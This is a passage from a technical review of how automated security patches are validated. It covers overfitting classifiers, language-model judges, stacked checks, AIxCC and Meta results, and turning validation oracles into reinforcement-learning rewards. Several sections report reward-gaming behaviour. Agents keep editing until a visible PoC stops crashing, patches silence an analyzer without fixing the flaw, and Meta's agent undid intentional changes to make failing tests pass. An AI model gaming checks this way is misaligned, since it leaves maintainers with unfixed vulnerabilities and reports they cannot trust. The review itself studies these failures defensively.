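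LLM4PatchCorrect's false-acceptance rate of 13% is lower than the 31% of Google's language-model judge, though the bugs are too different for a fair comparison. The classifier achieves this low rate by rejecting most patches, correct or overfitted. On the classical dataset, it was about 3.5 times as likely to accept a correct patch as an overfitted one, but only 1.6 times as likely to reject an overfitted patch as a correct one. Its acceptances were therefore more informative than its rejections, while the reverse was true of Google's judge. On RepairLLaMA's patches, the ratios were only 1.6 and 1.2, so neither verdict was very informative.

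Even with a better classifier, many of the accepted patches would be overfitted at these proportions. On Balance, the graph method accepted about 14% of overfitted patches and rejected about 13% of correct ones. With the same error rates on the classical dataset, only about 54% of the patches it accepted would be correct.

### A comparison with picking at random

Accuracy may not matter much to a developer who has several candidate patches and needs one that works. Williams and colleagues therefore also count how many patches the developer must read before finding a correct one. Their main baseline is to read the patches in random order. If a bug has N patches and K of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among the first n is

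P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the bug Lang-10, the tools produced three correct patches and seven overfitted ones. Reading five gives a 92% chance of finding a correct patch and reading six gives 97%, so the baseline for 95% confidence is six. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected all three correct patches, so a developer who trusted it would find none.

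A detector's count is the number of overfitted patches it accepts, plus one. The random baseline matched or beat LLM4PatchCorrect on 34 of the 45 bugs that had a correct patch (76%), and the BERT-based classifier on 38 (84%). Across the five detectors, this share ranged from 71% to 96%.

The abstract's claim that random selection outperforms the detectors overstates the result because it counts ties. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so random selection finds a correct patch on the first try and a detector can at best tie. On the other 29 bugs, LLM4PatchCorrect beat random selection 11 times, tied 3 times and lost 15 times. In 14 of those losses, it had rejected every correct patch.

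The comparison also slightly understates the detectors' usefulness, because it assumes that the developer reads all the wrongly accepted patches first, while the random reader needs only 95% confidence. It also leaves out the 47 classical bugs with no correct patch, where the right decision is to reject every patch, which a random reading order can't do. For someone deciding whether to merge a single security patch, those 47 bugs may be more relevant, and the error rates in the table are a better guide than the reading counts.

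The second baseline addresses that decision by ignoring the patch and answering "overfitted" with a fixed probability, which Williams and colleagues vary from 50% to 100%. Because no detector beat every version of this baseline on accuracy, they prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for all four kinds of right and wrong verdict and is zero for any such guesser. LLM4PatchCorrect scored 0.30 on the classical dataset, clearly above zero. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector was clearly better than guessing.

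### Bugs and tools in both training and test sets

Ordinary cross-validation assigns patches to training and test sets at random, so patches for one bug can end up in both, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of representations. A classifier may then classify a test patch correctly because it closely resembles a labelled patch for the same bug. For a new bug, the classifier would have no such patch to learn from.

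Holding out whole projects prevents this. It lowered the graph method's accuracy by 3 to 9 points, depending on the dataset. ComPass was 81.0% accurate on the project Chart when its labelled training patches came only from other projects, compared with 88.4% overall in ordinary cross-validation. Even this test may overstate accuracy, because the unlabelled code used in the first stage of training came from the Defects4J projects themselves. Testers who add rewritten copies of patches to the data, as Zhang and colleagues did for ComPass, also need to keep all copies of a patch on the same side of the split.

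When one project is held out for testing, the training set can still contain patches that the same repair tools made for other projects. A classifier can then learn that patches in Arja's style are usually wrong, since 187 of Arja's 203 patches among the 2,274 patches are overfitted. This rule would fail on a better tool whose patches had a similar style. A tester should remove all of one tool's patches from the training set, then measure how well the classifier judges them.

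### Labels from older repair tools

Most labelled patches come from tools that search through small edits or apply fixed templates. The incorrect patches from these tools can be crude, so a classifier may learn to associate crude code with overfitting. It would then tend to classify a language model's fluent patches as correct even when they are wrong.

On RepairLLaMA's patches, LLM4PatchCorrect's false-acceptance rate rose from 13% to 23%, and the rate for a static detector that relies on how natural the code looks rose from 51% to 77%. Williams and colleagues suggest that patches from language models look more natural than those from older tools. The two datasets also contain different bugs, so the repair tool may not explain the whole increase.

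RepairLLaMA is much less capable than the agents people now use, whose patches can look like a developer's, as the type check in mruby does. New labels for current agents' patches would show how a classifier handles them. Without those labels, a high score on Defects4J is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on such patches.

### Vulnerability patches

None of these four studies tested a classifier on vulnerability patches, so they don't measure how often one would falsely accept an overfitted patch as a root-cause fix. There are good reasons to expect classifiers to do worse on these patches than on Defects4J.

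The graph covers only the function that a patch changes, so a graph of the agent's mruby patch would not include the faulty comparison in the compiler. A classifier that rejected the one-word correction in Math-59 might well also reject the developers' mruby fix, which changed a small condition. The current graph builder also handles only Java, while most vulnerabilities in the patching benchmarks are in C and C++.

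Labels for a proper evaluation already exist. Yu and colleagues' patches for C and C++ bugs may be numerous enough to train a classifier, but their labels come from tests. Wang and colleagues' expert labels are more relevant to the question, but they cover only 57 symptom fixes. If a classifier accepted about 20% of those, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

Such a test should compare the classifier with a few simple rules, such as always giving the more common answer, using only word weights, or rejecting any patch that merely adds a check on the crash stack. A classifier that cannot beat the last rule on PatchBench has probably learned little more than where agents tend to put bad patches.

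## Combining checks into an accept-or-reject decision

Each of the checks described so far accepts some incorrect patches. A common remedy is to run several checks and accept a patch only if it passes all of them. An extra check then reduces the number of incorrect patches accepted only if it catches some that the earlier checks miss. An extra check also takes time and rejects some correct patches.

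### An order of checks for one patch

A tester can run the checks in this order and stop at the first rejection:

| Check | Reason to reject | What may still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The program does not compile | Everything about its behaviour |
| PoC and variants | An input still triggers a sanitizer error | Paths that no input reached, and wrong results without a crash |
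| Regression tests | A feature that used to work now fails | Features that have no test |
| Analyzer re-scan | The patch suppressed the alert or added a real defect | Defects that no rule covers, and flows the analyzer lost |
| Language-model judge | The patch violates a requirement that the judge can name | Requirements that the judge overlooked or never received |
| Human review | The cause remains, or intended behaviour has changed | Anything the reviewer misunderstood |

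None of these checks can certify that a patch fixes the root cause. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), built its repair system with this limit in mind. According to the team's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, a system can check that a patch is plausible but cannot fully verify that it is correct.

A failed build or a PoC that still crashes the program is enough to reject a patch. If an alert remains after a re-scan, a person should review the patch, because the alert may be a false alarm, as it was for HAProxy. A patch classifier that rejects half of all correct patches should not be used to reject patches on its own, though it could help decide which patches a person reads first.

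If a patch must pass every check, the order of the checks affects only the cost. Suppose check A costs *a* per patch and rejects a share *r* of patches, while check B costs *b* and rejects a share *s*. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *r*)*b* per patch on average, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *s*)*a*, so A should go first if *a*/*r* is smaller than *b*/*s*. Cheap checks that reject many patches should therefore run first, and human review should come last.

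The tester should also keep some checks hidden from the repair agent. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the checks an agent can see while it works from those reserved for the final decision. An agent that can rerun the PoC will keep editing until the crash stops, so passing that PoC is weak evidence that the patch is correct. Two AIxCC teams saved time by testing against a single PoC while writing a patch, then tested against several before submitting it.

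Retries weaken a judge in the same way. If a judge wrongly accepts 31% of bad patches and its errors on successive attempts are independent, an agent that submits three bad patches has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The tests must also be trustworthy. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of older repair tools in which the patched PHP interpreter was used to help evaluate its own test results. The scripts that decide whether a test passed should run outside the patched program, and a test that did not run should never count as a pass.

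### Wrong patches that passed every automatic check

AIxCC provides some of the best evidence on how many bad patches pass the build, the PoC and the tests. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the competition, examined its August 2025 final, which had 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand so that models could not have memorised the fixes.

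After the competition, the researchers gave the same vulnerabilities to two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks:

| Agent | Passed build, PoC and tests | Incorrect on expert review | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
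| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 45.6% |

Shen and colleagues summarise this study as finding that 16% to 38% of patches from Atlantis and Claude Code were incorrect despite passing all automatic validation. The 38% is Claude Code's figure above, and the 16% comes from Atlantis's competition submissions, 83.8% of which were correct. The two figures are not directly comparable because Atlantis chose which patches to submit and the organisers tested them against PoCs from every team, so some of its failures may have involved inputs it never had.

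Many of the errors would be hard to catch by testing with more crashing inputs. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because each pixel's conversion depends on its neighbours. Another, for a Java archive library, turned relative links into absolute ones during extraction, when it should only have checked where they pointed. For several infinite-loop bugs, agents added a fixed limit on iterations without fixing the cause.

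The competing teams' accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 100%. Zhang, Park and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tested patches against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model reflect on the patch. But the least accurate system, FuzzingBrain, had all three in some form. It used its language-model judge only on patches written without a PoC, and most of its errors came from bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges. Artiphishell, which reached 100%, fuzzed each patch for five minutes, but it also filtered strictly and may have patched easier bugs. The study did not remove checks one at a time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

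Newer models fix more vulnerabilities correctly, but automatic checks still accept some wrong patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested five models, each in two agent frameworks, on the same 63 vulnerabilities, with all 630 patches reviewed by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 vulnerabilities correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of that combination's patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

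### How much a second check helps

A judge could catch some of these remaining patches. If Google's judge is used only to reject patches, it rejects 49 of the 71 invalid patches that Shi and colleagues tested, along with 3 of the 44 valid ones. Of the 63 patches left, 22 are invalid, which lowers the invalid share from 62% to 35%.

A second check with the same error rates can then review the patches the first judge accepted. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it accepts 31% of the 22 invalid patches, or about 7, and about 38 of the 41 valid ones. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it accepts all 22 invalid patches.

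Real checks will usually fall somewhere in between. If the two sets of verdicts on invalid patches have a correlation ρ, the expected number of invalid patches left is

N × [p² + ρp(1 − p)]

where N is the number of invalid patches at the start and p is the false-acceptance rate of each check. With N = 71 and p = 0.31, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 14.

Google's data give one reason to expect some correlation. The judge wrongly accepted 14 of the 25 invalid patches that had divided the human raters, but only 8 of the other 46. Suppose every further check finds the same two groups hard and easy, but its errors are otherwise independent. A second check then leaves about 9 invalid patches (14 × 14/25 + 8 × 8/46), and a third leaves about 5:

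| Number of checks | Invalid patches left, independent errors | Invalid patches left, same patches hard for every check | Invalid patches left, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 22 |

Under either of the first two assumptions, three checks would leave about 36 of the 44 valid patches.

A tester can measure how much two checks' errors overlap by taking the labelled invalid patches that the first check accepted and counting how many the second also accepts. This needs more such patches than the 22 in Google's sample. If the second check accepted 11 of those 22, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 69%, which would barely distinguish independent errors from heavily shared ones.

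### Why two checks miss the same patches

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In Team Atlanta's trial, 145 of the 630 patches passed the automatic checks but were wrong, and these patches were for only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. If errors had been independent across the ten combinations of model and framework, about 58 vulnerabilities would have had at least one such patch. Part of the difference arises because each model was used in two combinations. But even if a model's two combinations had always erred together, independent errors across the five models would have affected about 46 vulnerabilities.

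A model acting as a judge may well approve the same mistakes that agents make when writing patches, because it may share their beliefs about what is safe. For one bug in Wireshark, a network-traffic analyser, many agents sized a memory operation with a packet length that an attacker could set to any value. For a bug in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous kind of lookup to certain protocols, when the right fix was to disable the lookup entirely.

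Two judges can also fail because they receive the same incomplete information. In the web-server library mongoose, the build combines several source files into one, but the sanitizer's report listed the original files. Agents patched those files instead of the combined one that the compiler used. A judge that started from the same report could easily approve such a patch, whichever model it ran on. A mistaken rubric misleads every judge that uses it, and a test can repeat the misunderstanding behind a patch if the same model wrote both.

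Showing the judge an analyzer's output also makes the two checks less independent. If a patch makes the analyzer lose track of a tainted file name, the re-scan reports nothing, and the judge's prompt includes that result as apparent evidence of a fix. If the judge relies on it, one error lets the patch pass both checks. A tester can measure this effect by running the judge with and without the scan result and counting the bad patches that pass only with it. An alert is safer to include than a clean result because it gives the judge a specific path to trace.

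Two checks that use the same model do not always make the same errors, however. *Learning From Developers* (2026), a study of patch validation for Linux, used language models to check model judgements one criterion at a time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its own judgements, it agreed with human reviewers on 96.25% of the criteria they examined, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash checked a small Gemma model, kappa was only 0.475, with 20 false acceptances and one false rejection. Both the checker and the model under review differed between the two tests, so the gap does not measure the effect of the checker alone. Still, the first result suggests that a model can check its own judgements well when the questions are narrow.

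Combining checks that rely on different evidence reduces shared errors more reliably. Fuzzing can reveal a crash that every reader missed, while a reader can notice that a patch discards valid data without crashing.

### Meta's repair agent

Meta has used such a combination in production, though for ordinary test failures and not specifically for vulnerabilities. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts work when a test fails in the company's code and gets feedback from static analysis and test runs as it edits. On a benchmark of 123 past failures, this feedback raised the share solved in one run from 28.5% to 42.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from the tests, since the agent solved 43.9% with test feedback alone and 34.1% with static analysis alone.

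A finished patch then goes through three automatic checks. The system checks that the failing test now passes, uses a language-model judge to predict whether an engineer would accept the patch, and runs continuous integration, a wider set of automatic builds and tests. Meta probably runs the judge before continuous integration because the judge uses fewer resources. A patch that passes all three checks goes to a human reviewer.

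The judge is a Llama-based model with ten examples each of acceptable and unacceptable patches in its prompt. Meta tested it on 244 of the agent's patches that engineers had labelled. The published counts determine the full table:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers say acceptable | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| Engineers say unacceptable | 115 | 72 | 187 |
| Total | 161 | 83 | 244 |

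Of the judge's 83 rejections, 72 were right, a precision of 86.7%. But it found only 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches, a recall of 38.5%. (The paper's results table attaches these figures to the acceptable class, but the counts in its text show that they belong to the unacceptable one.)

The judge's precision in rejecting patches is less impressive than it looks, because 77% of the patches were unacceptable and random rejections would have been right 77% of the time. The judge accepted 61% of the unacceptable patches, and 71% of all the patches it accepted were unacceptable. Cohen's kappa was only about 0.12.

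Meta wanted to save reviewers' time and keep their trust, and a weak filter can help if most of its rejections are right. The system discards rejected patches and logs them for later analysis and calibration of the judge. In the benchmark, the filter would have discarded 11 of the 57 good patches. Someone should therefore read a sample of the log, because otherwise nobody would notice if the judge began to reject more good patches.

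From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, or 31.5% of those reviewed. Many of the others were not necessarily wrong, since 47 of 100 sampled comments concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Meta credits its checks and the judge with catching poor patches, but it did not run the agent without the judge for comparison, so the judge's contribution in production is unknown.

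Meta also found that the agent sometimes fixed a test by undoing the change that had broken it, even when that change was intentional. Meta added a simple check that flags any patch closely matching a reversal of the earlier change. A specific rule like this may catch a known type of failure more reliably than a general judge.

### What review costs and when a person must decide

Automatic checks can be slow. Build times in the AIxCC projects ranged from 16 seconds to about 8 minutes. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building took most of that time for one Wireshark bug, so the system never finished a patch that one of its agents could write.

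Human review still costs more than language-model fees. Zhang, Park and colleagues tested two agents after the competition, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. The fees were $119.53 and $221.69 respectively, and reviewing the patches took a person-week for each agent. Wang and colleagues estimated that reviewing a patch takes 16 minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 31 hours to review all 115 of Google's patches, but only about 17 hours to review the 63 that the judge accepted.

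Skipping review rarely makes sense for a security patch. If 35% of accepted patches are invalid and the reviewer catches them all, a 16-minute review saves time on average whenever a bad patch would cause more than about 46 minutes of later work. After two independent checks, with 15% invalid, the threshold is still under two hours. If a missed vulnerability would cause 100 hours of work, skipping review saves time only when fewer than one accepted patch in 375 is bad. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would have to examine about 1,100 accepted patches and find no bad ones.

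Error rates measured elsewhere cannot safely replace that test. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 1Password researchers expected models to fix more than 67% of several newly disclosed vulnerabilities. The actual rate was much lower and varied widely between vulnerabilities and codebases.

A project with many low-risk patches may still have to ration its reviewers. Even then, a person should decide in these cases:

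- The checks disagree, for example if the judge rejects a patch that blocks every PoC variant.
- A check could not run, or nobody has a working PoC.
- The patch only adds a guard at the crash site, and the bad value came from somewhere else.
- The right behaviour is a matter of policy, such as whether Log4j should allow a risky lookup at all.

The reviewer should know the code. Some engineers at Meta passed the agent's patches on to colleagues because they lacked the context to judge them, and some patches were never reviewed. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a study of automated repair at Google, warns that its researchers' verdicts may differ from the code owners'. Even experts will not settle every case. Team Atlanta's reviewers could not agree on four patches, which were reasonable but imperfect. For such patches, the project's maintainers have to decide what they are willing to support.

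## Turning an oracle into a training reward

An oracle that accepts or rejects finished patches can also be used to train the model that writes them, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes a patch, the oracle gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring patches more likely. This method doesn't require a correct patch for the model to copy.

### From scores to updates

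Several of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the others work on similar lines. One training step looks like this:

1. The repair model receives a vulnerability and writes several patches, often eight.
2. The oracle gives each patch *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the patch's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
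4. The program adjusts the model so that patches with a positive advantage become more likely and patches with a negative one less likely.

If four patches receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that vulnerability.

A reward affects the update in the same way whether or not the patch is correct. Suppose the oracle accepts three patches that add a guard at the crash site and one that fixes the root cause. All four get the same advantage, so three patches train the model to write guards and only one trains it to fix the cause.

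### A reward for the two mruby patches

A simple reward could combine tests, an analyzer and a judge:

R = 0.5T + 0.2S + 0.3J

T is the share of tests passed, including the PoC. S is 1 if a re-scan reports no alert and 0 otherwise. J is a language-model judge's score from 0 to 1. The weights are only illustrative.

In the mruby case, assume that the developers' fix and the agent's type check both pass every test, and that the analyzer reports nothing on either. T and S are then 1 for both patches, and the reward depends on the judge:

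| How the judge scores | J, developers' fix | R, developers' fix | J, type check | R, type check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both patches reasonable | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Traces the bad count to the compiler | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Favours what looks like a security fix | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.97 |

The first judge produces a tie, and the third trains the model to write the wrong patch.

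Giving an unreliable judge a smaller weight does not always reduce its influence. If every patch in a group has the same T and S, the rewards differ only by 0.3 times the difference in J. Their standard deviation is also proportional to 0.3, so the factor cancels when the program divides by the standard deviation to compute the advantage. A weight of 0.01 would therefore give the judge as much influence on that update as a weight of 0.3. The weight does matter in training methods that skip this division.

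A weighted sum also lets one term make up for another. A patch that fails every test but satisfies the analyzer and the judge scores 0.5, the same as a patch that passes every test but leaves a false alarm in place and does not satisfy the judge. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, advises against sums in which other scores can offset a failed test. It recommends using the tests as a gate, so that the other terms count only for patches that pass. A gate would separate these two patches, but it would not break the tie in mruby, where both patches pass the tests.

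Google's judge accepted 93% of valid patches and 31% of invalid ones. If its errors were independent, it would break a tie between a valid and an invalid patch correctly 64% of the time, leave them tied 34% of the time, and give the invalid patch the higher reward 2% of the time. That signal is useful on average, but if the judge reliably accepts one kind of bad patch, such as a tidy type check, more samples will not correct the error.

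### Why repair often trains without running code

Tests and exploits would make a better reward, but few projects supply them in a form that a training program can run. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, examined pull requests (proposed code changes) from 11,854 popular Python projects. Only 28% of the pull requests that passed their filters came with tests. Preparing a runnable environment takes about seven minutes of human work per issue, even with a language model's help. A training step with 64 issues and eight attempts at each also needs hundreds of these environments at once, and some crash under the load.

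Those figures are for ordinary bugs, and a vulnerability also needs a working PoC. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SeCuRepair* that the large datasets of real vulnerabilities lack the build environments and test cases needed to run a patch. PatchBench has both, but its 213 tasks are few for training.

Static analyzers are hard to use as a training reward. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that CodeQL is too slow to scan thousands of samples at every step. Many analyzers also need code that compiles, but a training task may ask for a single C function, which may not compile on its own. Researchers have therefore turned to two signals that are faster to compute: how closely a patch resembles a known fix, and how a trained model rates it.

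### Rewarding resemblance to a known fix

Yang and colleagues built SeCuRepair to repair one C or C++ function at a time. They first train its model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a larger model's worked examples to teach it to diagnose a flaw before editing the code. They then use reinforcement learning, starting with fixes that change one or two places and later adding more scattered ones.

Yang and colleagues set the reward to zero if the patch does not parse. Otherwise, it is the average of four similarities to the developers' fix: the wording, the syntax tree, the flow of data between variables, and the order in which statements can run. They want to credit patches that do the same thing as the fix in different words, which a plain text comparison would penalise.

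Similarity to the developers' fix is only partly reliable as a reward. The repair tool's fix for the CPython cleanup bug is correct but shares little structure with the developers' fix, so it would get a low reward. Rewarding an incorrect patch is more dangerous. A patch for mruby that edited the right comparison but still used the wrong number would match the developers' fix almost perfectly on all four measures.

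The main measure of success was CodeBLEU, which also compares wording, syntax and data flow with the reference. SeCuRepair scored 36.1% on the BigVul dataset, against 29.6% before reinforcement learning and 25.9% for GPT-4o. Training therefore raised a score very close to the reward. Yang and colleagues also report that adding the three structural similarities to a wording-only reward raised CodeBLEU by 7.7% in relative terms. They attribute this rise to the model learning the logic of repairs, but some rise was likely anyway because CodeBLEU includes two of those three similarities.

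Four security experts also rated 309 patches from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning to the developers' fix. They gave at least a 3, which Yang and colleagues call a "workable draft", to 58% of SeCuRepair's patches and 50% of GPT-4o's. At 4 or above, the difference was nearly gone, with 55 patches from SeCuRepair and 50 from GPT-4o. The ratings are more independent than CodeBLEU, but both compare patches with the developers' fix. Nobody ran the patched code, so the study does not establish how many vulnerabilities SeCuRepair removed.

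### Rewarding a clean scan

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, as part of the reward for writing new programs. The reward is 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times Bandit's security score. The functional score gives partial credit: 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and the remainder in proportion to the tests passed. Without these steps, a small model that fails nearly every test would almost always get a functional score of zero.

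The evaluation covered four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts each. Bandit reported nothing on any of the programs, including the many that did not parse, so every program received the full 0.4 for security. Because a constant score gives the model no signal about which program is safer, this evaluation provides no evidence that the analyzer improved security. The score may have varied more during training.

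The functional result is also weak, since the best version passed at least one test on one of 20 prompts. The published rewards do not match the formula either. If 45% of the programs parse, the average reward must be at least 0.45, but the paper reports 0.40.

*SYNTHFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to repair. Its reward combines syntax, structure, alerts from the analyzer Semgrep and the results of public tests. During training, a small model called a router determines for each batch whether the repair model imitates known fixes or learns from the reward.

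For security, Zhang and colleagues count a repair as successful if Semgrep no longer reports the vulnerability. The system also uses Semgrep in the reward and to choose among candidate patches. A patch that stopped Semgrep from detecting the flaw without fixing it would therefore raise the reward, be selected and count as a success. The largest security improvement, reported as 14%, comes from two more successes in 16 test cases.

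The results for ordinary bugs are more reliable because they come from tests that the system never used. On 389 faulty C programs, a model trained only on the reward repaired 41, fewer than the 45 repaired by a model trained only to imitate fixes. The router raised the total to 50, and sampling 16 patches and choosing the best with the same kinds of signal then raised the total to 66. In this experiment, the oracle was much more useful for choosing a patch than for training the model.

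### Rewarding a trained detector's approval

SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues' system for training models to write secure code, replaces the analyzer with a trained detector. Its models write new code rather than repair existing code, but a repair model could use the same kind of reward. The detector is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on known vulnerable and fixed functions. It receives code and the type of weakness to look for, then reasons about the code before giving a verdict.

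Across four benchmarks, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, so its false-acceptance rate was about 19%. Its precision was 59%, meaning 41% of its warnings were false. On PrimeVul, one of the harder benchmarks, precision was 50%, which is no better than flagging samples at random if half of them were vulnerable.

A detector alone would reward an empty file, because code that does nothing contains no vulnerability. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each program with what the model wrote before training:

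r = format + V + L + V × L × (1 + similarity)

V is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the code has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 for a somewhat larger cut, and −2 beyond that. The similarity term measures how similar the syntax trees are, from 0 to 1, and the format term is 1 if the code is marked correctly.

With a similarity of 0.8, a program that passes the detector earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. The same program earns only 2 if the detector flags it. An empty program that passes earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so deleting all the code earns less than leaving the flaw in. But the formula includes no tests, so an unsafe program of the right length and shape also earns 7.6 if the detector misses the flaw.

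For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues replaced the detector with the vulnerability checks built into two public benchmarks, CWEval and CyberSecEval. They calculated an effective safety rate, which gives credit for secure code only to the extent that it also works. CWEval uses unit tests to measure whether code works. CyberSecEval has no such tests, so they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the code.

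| Model | CyberSecEval, before | CyberSecEval, after | CWEval, before | CWEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.0% | 25.8% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26.5% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.0% | 37.3% | 32.9% | 34.3% |

The advertised improvement of about 10% is relative, and the models gained between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points when averaged over the two benchmarks. The gain was smaller on CWEval, where tests checked whether the code worked, and one model got slightly worse there. By comparison, two earlier training methods lowered the average rate on all three models, usually because the code stopped working.

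The detector also seems to have contributed. When Wu and colleagues removed its term from the reward for the larger Qwen model, the effective safety rate fell by 2.6 points, most of the 3.4 points that training had added. Apparently, an unreliable detector can still help improve a model, at least over a training run of this length.

Vul-R2, a 2025 system, uses a learned verifier for repair. Masud and colleagues class it with SecCoderX because both use a model's judgement instead of comparison with a reference. For any such system, a rise in the verifier's approval is evidence of better repairs only if another measure, preferably one based on execution, also rises.

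### Why good ranking is not enough

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that a scorer that is good at picking the best of several patches can still fail badly as a reward. They trained two scorers for coding agents, which they call verifiers A and B. Using them to choose among an agent's finished attempts raised the share of solved tasks by nearly the same amount, 4.7% with A and 4.5% with B. When they were used as rewards, training with A produced steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

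Choosing a patch uses only the highest score, but training uses all of them. Suppose two scorers, P and Q, rate the same four patches. The "push" is the score minus the group's mean:

| Patch | Score from P | Push | Score from Q | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.225 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.3 | −0.375 |
| Incorrect | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.125 |
| Incorrect | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.025 |

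Both scorers choose a correct patch. But training with Q would make both incorrect patches more likely and one of the correct patches less likely.

Shum and colleagues therefore measure two more properties. The first, discrimination, is the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random incorrect one. It is usually called AUC, and random scoring gives 0.5. P has an AUC of 1 and Q has 0.5. The second, calibration, is whether the scores match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the attempts scoring around 0.9 are correct. To measure calibration, they sort the scores into ten bins and average the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct attempts, weighted by bin size.

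Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. This is good evidence that how well a verifier picks the best candidate is a poor test of its value as a reward. It is weaker evidence about calibration in particular, because A was better on both measures. The two were also trained on different data, A on several sources with two successes for every failure and B on a single source with four failures for every success.

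The mathematical argument for calibration is also incomplete. Shum and colleagues derive it for the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which uses the raw score as the reward, and say that it extends easily to methods like GRPO. But those methods subtract the group's mean score from each patch's score, so a scorer that rates every patch 0.2 too high produces the same update as one that doesn't. Miscalibration does harm there when it differs between patches in the same group, such as when the scorer overrates guards but not root-cause fixes.

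Shum and colleagues trained their final scorer, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts. Its input is the patch and the agent's whole trajectory, which is the record of the agent's remarks, commands and results. Its output is yes or no, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the score *s*. Shum and colleagues combined this score with test results to form the training reward. An attempt that passes the tests receives 1 + *s*, a finished attempt that fails receives *s*, and an unfinished one receives *s* − 0.5. Because *s* lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch can't receive a higher reward than a passing one.

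On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward led to 54.8% of tasks solved, against 51.8% for tests alone. SWE-RM alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, it did about as well as tests:

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
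| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated scorer learned from only 5,000 attempts, so its results again reflect more than calibration.

These evaluations ran the patched code, so success did not depend on the scorer's score. For security, however, SWE-RM's training labels are a problem, because an attempt counted as correct if it passed the supplied tests. Overfitted patches could therefore be marked as successes, and SWE-RM learned to predict whether a patch is plausible. If both mruby patches passed the tests, both would earn at least 1, and nothing in the scorer's training would favour the one that fixed the cause.

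### What the scorer reads

A trajectory gives a scorer more context than a diff, but much of it is the agent's own account of its work. R2E-Gym, a 2025 collection of coding tasks with runnable environments, came with a scorer that reads both the trajectory and the patch. According to Shum and colleagues, this scorer was trained on 3,321 attempts by Claude 3.5 in ten projects. Because the sample is so narrow, the scorer could easily learn to respond to Claude's habits, such as the way the model explains a change or announces success, as well as to the code.

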